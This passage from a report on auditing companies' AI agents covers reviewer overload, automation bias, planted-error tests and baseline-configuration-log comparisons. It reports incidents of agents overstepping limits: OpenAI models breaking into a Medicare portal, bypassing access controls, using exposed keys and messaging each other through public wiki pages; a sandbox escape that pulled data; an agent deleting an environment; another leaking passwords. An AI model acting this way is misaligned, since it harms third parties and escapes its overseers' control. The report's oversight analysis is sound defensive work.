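The sum covers every combination of models i and j, in both orders, and a model's similarity to itself is 1. If every pair of different models had a similarity of 0.5, H* would be 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73, and the three models would offer little more diversity than one.

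To estimate c, the company could give the models the same tasks and see how often they fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times and compares each answer from one model with each answer from the other. It then takes the pairs with at least one wrong answer and calculates the share in which both models give the same wrong answer.

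The index is harder to calculate when software is bought, because a supplier may not disclose its base model. The retailer could calculate H twice, first treating every undisclosed model as different and then treating them all as model A. The true value should lie between the two results if model A is already the most common.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Evidence suggests that different models make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

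Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One pair of models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A supplier's name may therefore be a poor guide to how different a model is.

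In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent passed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Their failures were less closely linked when one agent ran on a different model, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no consistent further difference.

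Two agents from different vendors still failed together on 79% of the missions in which either failed. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates of about 38% and 37% would have produced an overlap of 23%. Some of the overlap may come from the first agent passing bad work to the second. But in tests where agents never saw each other's work, those running the same model also failed together more often than those running different models. The main model was small and failed often, so the exact percentages may not apply to stronger agents.

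Using different models can reduce risk even when they share mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had five agent systems using 23 models write a missile-interception program in three programming languages. They ran the 48 versions that passed an initial test on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared mistakes came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Yet taking a majority vote among three versions reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million cases.

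*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from another study, which covered twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. A company that uses a second model to check the first can expect some benefit, but it shouldn't multiply the two models' error rates as if their failures were independent.

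Changing the model also does little if all the agents rely on the same bad information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers who could approve a change with two votes. When all three used the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe change about 97% of the time, whether or not their models differed. Giving them separate routes to the evidence cut the rate to 6.7%. The researchers programmed the reviewers' behaviour, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs. The result is still a good reason to calculate the concentration index for data sources, instructions and tool servers too.

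### Collective discrimination

Shared information can also produce a harmful pattern without any agent breaking its own rules. The Santander researchers use the example of lenders' AI systems and people with little credit history. They describe two groups of applicants who are equally likely to repay, but the agents' estimates are less certain for the group with shorter histories. Each agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

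score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

In the simulation, the uncertainty is 0.30 for one group and 0.65 for the other. With caution set to 0.3, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.195. The local check requires only that applicants with the same score receive the same decision. Every agent passes this check, but more people in the group with shorter histories fall below the threshold.

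This counterexample proves that passing local checks doesn't guarantee an acceptable overall result. The researchers then simulated 200 such agents, which became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no agent violated the local check. When the program monitored the overall gap and restricted the most cautious agents, it held the gap at 5.2 points, close to the chosen limit of five.

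The experiment used simple decision rules, with no language models or real bank data. The program increased the agents' caution by a small random amount at each step, so the growing gap largely reflects the program's design. The successful control also relied on immediate, perfect information about the gap. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues say that the sizes of these effects won't carry over to real banks, and that their proposed controls still need field testing.

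It is also unclear how collective this discrimination is, because each agent's approval rates already differ between the two groups and a better local check could have caught the problem in a single agent. But combining agents can produce a gap larger than any single agent's. As an invented example, suppose an applicant must pass four agents, each of which approves 90% of one group and 85% of the other. If the decisions are independent, about 66% of the first group pass all four (0.9⁴), compared with 52% of the second (0.85⁴). Each agent's gap is within a limit of five percentage points, but the final gap is more than 13 points.

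Kim and colleagues provide evidence from actual language models, although they studied separate employers, not agents inside one organisation. They had models rate real CVs against real job descriptions, then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% received none.

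A reviewer can look for such effects by comparing how different groups fare after each agent and at the end of the process. This requires reliable information about who belongs to each group, which a company may not have. Under US fair-lending law, supervisors and courts can examine a lender's overall pattern of outcomes, so showing that each agent passed its own checks may not be an adequate defence.

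## Whether people can supervise the whole portfolio

V leaves out every action that a person approved first, even if that person never read the request. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that a bank's claim about an agent's level of autonomy fails if the approval logs show people accepting requests reflexively. A review therefore has to test whether supervision works across all the agents that share the same reviewers.

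### The load on reviewers

Suppose a company's agents send 9,000 approval requests a week, and a proper check takes two minutes. Ten reviewers each have 25 hours a week for this work.

demand: 9,000 × 2 / 60 = 300 hours

supply: 10 × 25 = 250 hours

load: 300 / 250 = 120%

The reviewers can properly check 7,500 requests a week, which is 1,500 fewer than they receive. Either the queue grows by 1,500 every week, or the reviewers keep up by cutting the average check to 100 seconds, which is harder to notice than a growing queue.

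The two-minute estimate should come from timing people who check carefully and have no queue waiting. If the reviewers already rush and the company takes the time from its logs, the estimate might be one minute, and the calculated load would be only 60%.

A specialist can also be overloaded even when the average load is manageable. If only one of the ten reviewers can judge the 1,200 weekly requests about supplier contracts, she has 40 hours of work and only 25 hours to do it, a load of 160%. The company should calculate the load separately for each group of reviewers who can replace one another, and use a separate checking time for each type of request.

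Requests arrive unevenly, so the company needs some spare capacity. The table shows four ways to reach a load of 80%.

| Option | Change | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Retire agents or tasks that produce 3,000 requests a week | People do that work themselves, or nobody does |
| More reviewers | Employ 15 instead of ten | Higher costs, and time to train them |
| Slower agents | Limit the agents to 6,000 requests a week | Work waits, and the backlog grows if demand stays the same |
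| Automatic approval | Let agents take 3,000 reversible actions a week without asking | Authorised autonomy rises |

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the work, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. They also accept automatic approval of low-risk, reversible actions, as long as people still review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large impact.

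Automatic approval takes the least effort, but it reduces supervision. In this example it adds as many as 39,000 actions a quarter to V and moves the agents concerned from Gartner's third level to its fourth. The company therefore has to approve and record the change as a rise in authorised autonomy. If a busy team switches the prompts off without that approval, the increase is unauthorised.

Sending people more actions to review can reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer checking 125 actions taken by programming agents. Most of the actions were chosen because they were hard to judge. The reviewer made no mistakes in the first 50 checks, then became less reliable with each additional one. When the reviewer had to check everything, 39% of dangerous actions got through. When software sent the reviewer only the 72% of actions it scored as riskiest, 22%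 of dangerous actions got through, including those the software had wrongly allowed. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the simulation shows how extra reviews could reduce safety but not how often they do.

### How often people catch mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers studied it in aviation long before language models existed. More recent experiments have tested people who supervise AI agents.

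Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and contained a silent error that passed the checks in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

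Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they dealt with the silent error and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time probably went into repairs, so the gap doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors. Programming skill helped, with the six beginners fixing 17% of silent errors and the seven advanced programmers fixing 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

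A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent errors in the task immediately after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it needs confirmation.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who worked outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or rejected every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model referred to them, including all seven excessive ones. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action.

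| Group | Average number of prompts | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% |
| Model decides what to refer | 10 | 54% |
| Rules written in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

When every action needed their approval, people still approved 96 of 238 excessive ones. Thirty of those were calls to an airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Excluding these calls, people approved 32% of the excessive actions.

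The group with rules did worst because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Fewer prompts therefore didn't make people more selective. But the simulation put nobody's money or data at risk, and Yan recruited some participants for this group after the initial random assignment.

Reports from real use describe similar weaknesses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had allowed all actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports can't show how often users catch an agent's mistakes, because people seldom report a mistake they stopped in time.

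*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. Developers who did this would have missed every silent error in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

Evidence from medicine is more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. In 12 of those 120, the pathologist adopted the AI's wrong answer and was less accurate as a result. This count excludes cases in which the pathologist would have been wrong anyway.

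*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

Expertise may explain part of the difference between these results and those for agents. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The evidence was much weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. A company should therefore be cautious about applying these rates to its own staff, who may be experts but must check hundreds of requests a week.

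### Indicators of poor supervision

Reid and colleagues list six indicators for tracking reviewers' work. The interpretations in the table are suggestions for using them in a quarterly review.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the queue | Requests wait longer every week | A short seasonal rush |
| Approvals per hour | More than the 30 that two-minute checks allow | The requests have become simpler |
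| Time spent per item | Many approvals within seconds | The reviewer read several requests first, then approved them together |
| Escalation rate | Reviewers stop passing difficult cases to a colleague | Clearer rules |
| Override rate | Reviewers hardly ever reject or change a proposal | The agent makes few mistakes |
| Planted errors detected | Reviewers miss errors that they catch when they have more time | The test cases were unusually hard |

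The override rate is especially easy to misread. If reviewers reject only genuine mistakes, then:

override rate = share of proposals that are wrong × share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch

Suppose 1% of one agent's proposals are wrong and its reviewers catch all of them. Another agent is wrong 10% of the time, but its reviewers catch only a tenth of the mistakes. Reviewers override both agents 1% of the time. If each agent sends 9,000 proposals a week, the first agent's reviewers let no mistakes through and the second's let through 810.

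Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The rate could be high because people stop paying attention after many prompts, as Anthropic describes, or because the agent usually proposes acceptable actions.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how reviewers' acceptance rates change as they tire. If the company distributes requests randomly over the day and reviewers reject 4% in the first hour but 1% in the last, the drop is unlikely to be due to the agent's quality.

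Measures of activity and confidence are less useful. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a silent error spent 62% of the task not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking, while those who missed it spent 43%. Both groups were almost equally confident, so asking reviewers how sure they are would reveal little.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A planted-error test measures the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, which the override rate can't show. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting known mistakes or replays of near misses into the normal stream of approvals. A company could run the test in four steps:

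1. Choose consequential errors that automatic checks miss, such as an invoice with a changed bank account.
2. Ask experienced staff to examine each case without time pressure, to confirm that a careful reviewer can find the error.
3. Put the cases into the queue at normal working load. Reviewers should know that tests take place but not which requests are tests, and software must block a planted action even if someone approves it.
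4. Record which errors the reviewers catch, how busy they were, and how many correct requests they reject. Someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

The planted errors should be spaced far apart in time. If a visible failure makes people briefly more careful, planting several errors in one morning would make their supervision look better than it usually is.

Suppose the company plants 60 errors in a quarter and its reviewers stop 42, or 70%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 80%. The reviewers stop 24 of 28 errors in quiet hours (86%) but only 18 of 32 in busy ones (56%), which suggests the main problem is overload. If they did equally badly in quiet hours, the company would need to look at their training and what the approval screen shows them.

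The result also gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes get through. If reviewers reject 2% of genuine requests and are right each time, and they catch 70% of mistakes, then about 2.9% of genuine requests are wrong (0.02 / 0.7). Reviewers miss about 0.9%, or roughly 77 of the 9,000 requests each week. This assumes that real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones.

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of reviewers' reliability, because reviewers who catch 20 errors out of 20 might still miss up to 14% in the long run.

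The company should set a minimum detection rate for each type of action before the test. If reviewers fall below it, the portfolio profile should also show a second V that counts the actions they approved as unchecked. At 9,000 requests a week and an approval rate of 98%, this would add about 115,000 actions a quarter. The second figure overstates the problem, because the reviewers do catch some mistakes, but it shows how much of the portfolio depends on them.

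Several changes could improve a poor result:

- Show the effect of an action, such as the files an agent will delete, as well as the command.
- Make rejecting a request as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.
- Give reviewers the power to stop an agent and reverse its actions.
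- Rotate reviewers between tasks, and let them make some decisions without AI to keep their skills.
- Choose reviewers who don't benefit from approval.
- Tell reviewers their results. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% after seeing how their first three programs had done, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

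### The dispute over approving every action

Some people would require human approval for every action an agent takes. The best argument is that approval can prevent an irreversible mistake, whereas someone monitoring the agent may notice it only after the money has gone. Yan's experiment offers some support, since the group that had to review every action blocked more excessive ones than any other group. But each person made only 18 decisions, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers who make 900 a week.

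Anthropic argues that mandatory approval of every action would create "friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. Its evidence is that experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

This evidence shows how users behave but not whether their agents do less harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer restrictions on agents. It acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before release. It also acknowledges that the shift towards monitoring may be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is another reason for caution, because people who often used agents were no better at catching silent errors.

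Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approvals with a check by another AI model. In tests, this check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Participants who reviewed every action in Yan's experiment missed 40%, but they judged different actions, so the figures don't show that the model is better than a person. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The programmer Simon Willison considers it better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but objects that, by a later estimate, it would still let 11% of cases through.

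Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that agents will always need human oversight because failure is a normal part of how they work. It adds that putting a person in the loop isn't enough, and that developers must deliberately build the means to oversee an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes several such means, including reviewing a plan before the agent starts, changing a proposed action, and redirecting the agent partway through a task.

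The choice between approval and monitoring should depend on whether people have time to undo a mistake. If the retailer holds small refunds for a day, staff can monitor them and cancel the wrong ones. If the money leaves immediately, only a check beforehand can prevent the loss. Prior approval is therefore worth requiring for actions that are irreversible and could do serious harm, as long as reviewers have time to check them.

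Requiring human approval for every action could weaken the checks on high-risk ones. Gartner analyst Shiva Varma told IT-Online that time pressure and approval fatigue can weaken approvals and create "a false sense of safety". In a company whose reviewers are already at 120% of capacity, adding 3,000 harmless actions a week would raise their load to 160% and leave 75 seconds for each check, including checks on irreversible payments.

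## Finding unauthorised expansions by comparing records

A reviewer can only refuse requests she sees. The retailer's team leader never saw the refund agent's 230 excess refunds, so a planted-error test of her checking would not have revealed them. Somebody has to compare the approved baseline, the current configuration and the action log to find an unauthorised expansion like this before it does damage.

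### How autonomy grows without approval

Autonomy can grow without approval in at least seven ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of growth | Example at the retailer | Usual cause | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added permission or tool | An engineer connects the refund agent to the store-credit service | Staff | History of permission changes |
| Weakened approval setting | The refund limit rises from €50 to €200 | Staff | History of settings |
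| New model behind the same agent | The new version passes fewer complaints to staff | Staff or supplier | Model version, share of cases passed on |
| Inherited access | A manager runs the stock agent under her own login, so it can open payroll files | Staff | Accounts that the agent uses |
| Supplier's update | A helpdesk feature that summarised tickets starts closing them | Supplier | Release notes, new settings |
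| New purpose | The marketing team uses the refund agent to pay product reviewers | Staff | Requests that the agent receives |
| Action outside instructions | The supplier agent can't open a price list, so it logs in with a password it found in a file | The agent | Action log |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), a blog post about a survey, lists four common causes of what it calls scope violations: people give agents more access to connected systems than the work needs, people write ambiguous instructions, agents break a goal into steps that nobody approved, and agents drift from the original intent as they repeat their loop.

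An expansion of autonomy that a person caused requires different evidence from one that the agent caused. When a person changes a setting, a change history usually records their name and the time. The organisation can restore the old setting and block further changes made without approval.

An agent can go beyond its instructions without any change to its settings, so the change history may be empty. Reviewers then need a record of the task it received and the steps it took, including failed attempts. Restoring the settings won't help if they never changed, and a stricter instruction may fail as the old one did. A block outside the agent, such as a network rule that lets it reach only approved addresses, is more dependable.

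An agent can also change settings itself. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an agent that resolves IT tickets, with access to a cloud console, raises its own privileges to fix a fault. The change history should then list the agent's account as the author. But if the agent works under an engineer's login, the history will show the engineer's name, and reviewers may wrongly blame the engineer.

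In many cases, a person grants too much access and the agent then uses it in a way nobody expected. Reviewers should record both causes, since fixing one leaves the other in place.

### The comparison step by step

To be comparable, the three records must use the same terms, with one line for each type of action, such as "pay a refund of up to €50 without approval". Let B be the actions the approved baseline lets the agent take without prior approval, C the actions its current configuration lets it take, and L the actions its log shows it taking.

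| Difference | What it means | First response |
|---|---|---|
| C goes beyond B | Unapproved grant | Restore the baseline, or ask for approval |
| L goes beyond B but stays within C | The agent has used an unapproved grant | Also check the actions it took |
| L goes beyond C | A control failed, or the agent found an unknown route | Block the action and investigate |
| C goes beyond L | The agent has permission that it didn't use | Consider withdrawing it |
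| B goes beyond C | The organisation approved something that nobody switched on | Ask whether the approval is still needed |

Reviewers repeat six steps for each agent:

1. Take the approved baseline from its read-only file.
2. Export the current configuration and the history of every change during the quarter. An export from the last day alone would miss a limit that somebody raised in July and lowered in September.
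3. Collect the action log, including refused attempts, and compare each action with the settings in force at that moment.
4. List every difference between the three records.
5. Match every change to an approval record. The record has to name this agent and this change, come from someone with the authority to approve it, and be older than the change. Flag every change without such a record.
6. Decide whether staff, a supplier or the agent caused each finding, and send it to the person who can correct it.

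The log should include refused attempts because they can be an early warning. An agent that tries forty times to open the payroll system and fails has stayed within its configuration, but reviewers learn what it might do with more access. NHI Management Group's *How do you know if an autonomous agent has exceeded its intended*, a guidance page on the accounts that software uses, likewise recommends logging successful and denied tool calls.

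### The refund agent in all three records

The table applies the comparison to the refund agent. Its figures are invented.

| Item | Approved baseline | Current configuration | Log for the quarter | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds without approval | Up to €50 | Up to €200 | 230 of 4,100 above €50, the largest €140 | Unapproved grant, partly used |
| Total per day | €3,000 | €3,000 | €2,860 on the busiest day | None |
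| Complaints that mention an injury | Staff approve | Staff approve | Seven refunds without approval | Failed control |
| Tools | Order database, payment service, email | The same, plus store credit | No use of store credit | Unapproved grant, unused |
| Model | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 since 3 August | Staff approved 44% of refunds before the change and 37% after | Change approved late |

The change history lists the engineer's name beside the €200 limit, but no approval record matches the change. The limit goes back to €50, and somebody checks whether the 230 refunds above that amount were justified.

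The seven injury refunds have a different cause. The payment service holds a refund only if the agent has labelled the complaint as an injury. The agent had instructions to apply the label, but it missed complaints with phrases such as "burnt my hand". The people who built the control had relied on the agent to follow those instructions. A better control would use separate software to search each complaint for such phrases and hold the refund if it finds one.

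The reviewers find an approval for the store-credit tool, but it lists only the loyalty agent. The engineer had connected both agents to the tool at the same time. The refund agent never used it, so removing that agent's access should not disrupt the retailer's work.

The head of customer service approved the new model on 17 August, two weeks after the engineer had installed it. Her approval covers the agent only from that date, so its use of the model before then remains unauthorised. The fall from 44% to 37% might be due to the new model, or customers might have made smaller claims in August. The retailer can investigate by giving both versions the test complaints stored with the baseline.

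Reviewers would have found no sign of the injury refunds in the settings alone, and they would have missed the store-credit tool if they had checked only the log.

Reviewers should check a full year's log before withdrawing an unused permission that the organisation approved. An agent that handles Christmas returns, for example, may need its highest limit only in December. Reviewers can withdraw an unused permission immediately if nobody approved it.

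### What the three records cannot show

If an agent has no log, reviewers should mark its actions as unknown, not as zero. They can check other agents' logs against the records of the systems that received the actions. If the payment service processed 900 payments from the delivery agent but the agent's log contains only 860, reviewers should find out why 40 are missing before they trust the rest of the log.

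Such gaps appear to be common. In SailPoint's *AI agents* (2025), a survey of IT and security staff at companies with at least 1,000 employees, 52% said their company could track and audit all the data an agent accessed, 34% said it couldn't, and 14% didn't know.

Shared accounts hide which agent took an action. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, many agents run on shared credentials, inherited permissions or access tied to whoever created them. In SailPoint's survey, 64% of respondents said that an agent typically needs several identities. Reviewers then have to combine the permissions of all the agent's accounts before comparing them with the baseline, and also trace the access it gets through other agents.

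Agents outside the register have no baseline, but the comparison can still help to find them. Any logged action that matches neither a registered agent nor a member of staff is a reason to search for an unregistered agent.

The hardest expansion to detect is the use of a permitted action for an unapproved purpose. For example, if the marketing team has the refund agent pay €30 to each product reviewer, the payments are below the limit, go through an approved tool and appear in the log. All three records match, and only the reason for the payments is wrong. To detect this, the people conducting the quarterly review would have to read a sample of the requests or look for inconsistencies, such as a refund with no matching complaint.

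### Monitoring behaviour between reviews

Behavioural monitoring can find some of what the comparison misses. Software establishes an agent's normal pattern, such as the number of actions per hour, the systems it uses, and the share of cases it passes to people, and alerts staff when the agent departs from it. This might catch refunds issued without a complaint, even if nobody had thought to forbid them.

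Monitoring for unusual volume caught an AI agent's bulk download from WorkOS, which provides infrastructure for software developers, on the day it happened, but five days after the agent's first confirmed access. The agent did not belong to WorkOS. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), an outside researcher said it had escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The first confirmed access, to an internal sales tool, was on 25 October. On 30 October the agent retrieved records in bulk, and WorkOS noticed the unusually high number of queries, traced them to the tool and removed public access.

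Slow growth is harder to catch. Suppose the refund agent's average payment rises by 3% every week, and the software raises an alarm only if the average differs from the previous week's by more than 10%. The alarm never sounds, but after 13 weeks the average payment has risen by 47% (1.03¹³ ≈ 1.47). The software would catch this rise if it compared each week with a fixed period from when the organisation approved the agent. But if the agent was already exceeding its authority during that period, the software would treat the excess as normal.

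Alerts also have to reach someone in time. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 58% of organisations said detecting and responding to an incident takes at least five hours. An agent that performs 200 actions an hour would perform 1,000 in five hours.

NHI Management Group therefore recommends checking each tool call before it runs against the current task, the sensitivity of the data and any signs of risk. It also recommends credentials that expire when the task ends. It acknowledges that these measures slow agents down and add work, and that no universal standard exists yet. The checks depend on somebody describing the task precisely enough for software to recognise a departure from it. Every alert system also produces false alarms, which auditors will have to measure.

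### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's models broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the company found out only when it searched old logs. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's explanation. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI expected it to use published statistics. The model was not intended for release and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

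It first tried to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. It then turned to the portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found that it could send commands to the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI says its review found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records.

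| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for reporting security flaws | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
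| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's email because it dates the breach to 18 June, the US date at the time.

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of agent runs, a review it started after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, the evidence might have gone unnoticed in the logs for longer. The Australian government didn't detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

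OpenAI had approved research with public information, the configuration gave the model live internet access, and the log contained commands on somebody else's server. Comparing these three records at the end of June might have found the commands after 11 days. Nobody could read billions of runs by hand, but software could have selected those with repeated refusals, and the failed attempts at the health institute might have put this run at the top of the list.

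OpenAI's staff chose live internet access and weaker safeguards, but the model itself decided to enter the server. OpenAI's view of the Hugging Face attack changed similarly. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security issue, then concluded that its models had resorted to unapproved strategies to solve hard tasks.

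The company has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and supplies stored copies of web pages instead. It says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted a team for urgent review, but this is its own assessment and concerns an attack its staff already understand.

Findings from old logs can also change. OpenAI's email of 10 September said the review had found no evidence of access to credentials. The later statement in IT-Online lists credentials among what the model retrieved from Services Australia. An organisation that reports an incident early should expect to correct some details, and should keep each version of its findings.

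The wider review found similar behaviour elsewhere. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations by 25 September. Its models had bypassed access controls, used exposed passwords and keys, and posted messages to one another on public wiki pages. A wiki page wouldn't appear in an agent's list of approved connections, so reviewers would have to read the log to discover that the agents were communicating through it.

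### Cases inside companies

The best-documented case in an ordinary company's operations is also the most disputed. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let the company's programming agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to examine their costs. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the service was interrupted for 13 hours. Employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which they normally would.

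Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption. It blames user error, a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It also says the event was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer enquiries. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

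According to Amazon, Kiro inherited the engineer's access, which is one way an agent's autonomy can grow without approval. If the engineer's permissions were broader than expected, Kiro's were too. Comparing those permissions with an approved baseline could have revealed the excess before Kiro deleted anything, whoever was to blame. But the published accounts don't show whether an engineer with the same permissions would have made the same choice, so it's unclear whether using an agent made the mistake more likely.

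Employees also told the Financial Times that another Amazon AI tool had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon told the newspaper that both incidents were user error, and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its later post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Explanations can change inside a company too. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, initially listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one of them involved AI, and that AI was not the cause. Quarterly reviewers should therefore preserve the original logs and every version of an incident report, so that later reviewers can check the stated cause.

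In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that the agent posted its answer on a company forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and engineers had unauthorised access to sensitive company and user data for almost two hours. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the duration as over two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that nobody had mishandled user data.

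Meta stresses that the agent only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer should have checked. That fairly describes how the data became accessible, but the agent also published something its user had not approved. The reports don't establish whether an approval control failed or nobody had set one. The comparison would settle this from the agent's settings. It would be less useful for the data exposure, because an employee made the change that opened the data.

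Some agents repeat the same mistake. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a programming assistant that couldn't find a settings file, so it read all the variables stored on the computer and exposed working passwords. It did something similar in ten sessions. If an agent starts each session without remembering the last, a warning in one session won't prevent the next leak. The remedy is to keep working passwords where the agent can't read them.

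Detection time seems to depend partly on the kind of harm. Customers and engineers soon notice an outage, but when an agent copies a file, nothing goes missing for them to notice. Public cases probably make detection look faster than it is, because they exclude expansions that nobody has found yet.

### How often agents exceed their scope

A widely repeated claim is that 80% of organisations have seen their AI agents act beyond their intended scope. It comes from a survey that SailPoint, which sells software for managing identities and access, commissioned from the research firm Dimensional Research. The 353 respondents, who all had security responsibilities, could choose several answers to a question about what actions their companies' agents had performed "beyond its intended scope".

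| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Accessed unintended systems | 39% |
| Accessed inappropriate data | 33% |
| Allowed the download of inappropriate data | 32% |
| Shared inappropriate data | 31% |
| Used the internet | 26% |
| Revealed access credentials | 23% |
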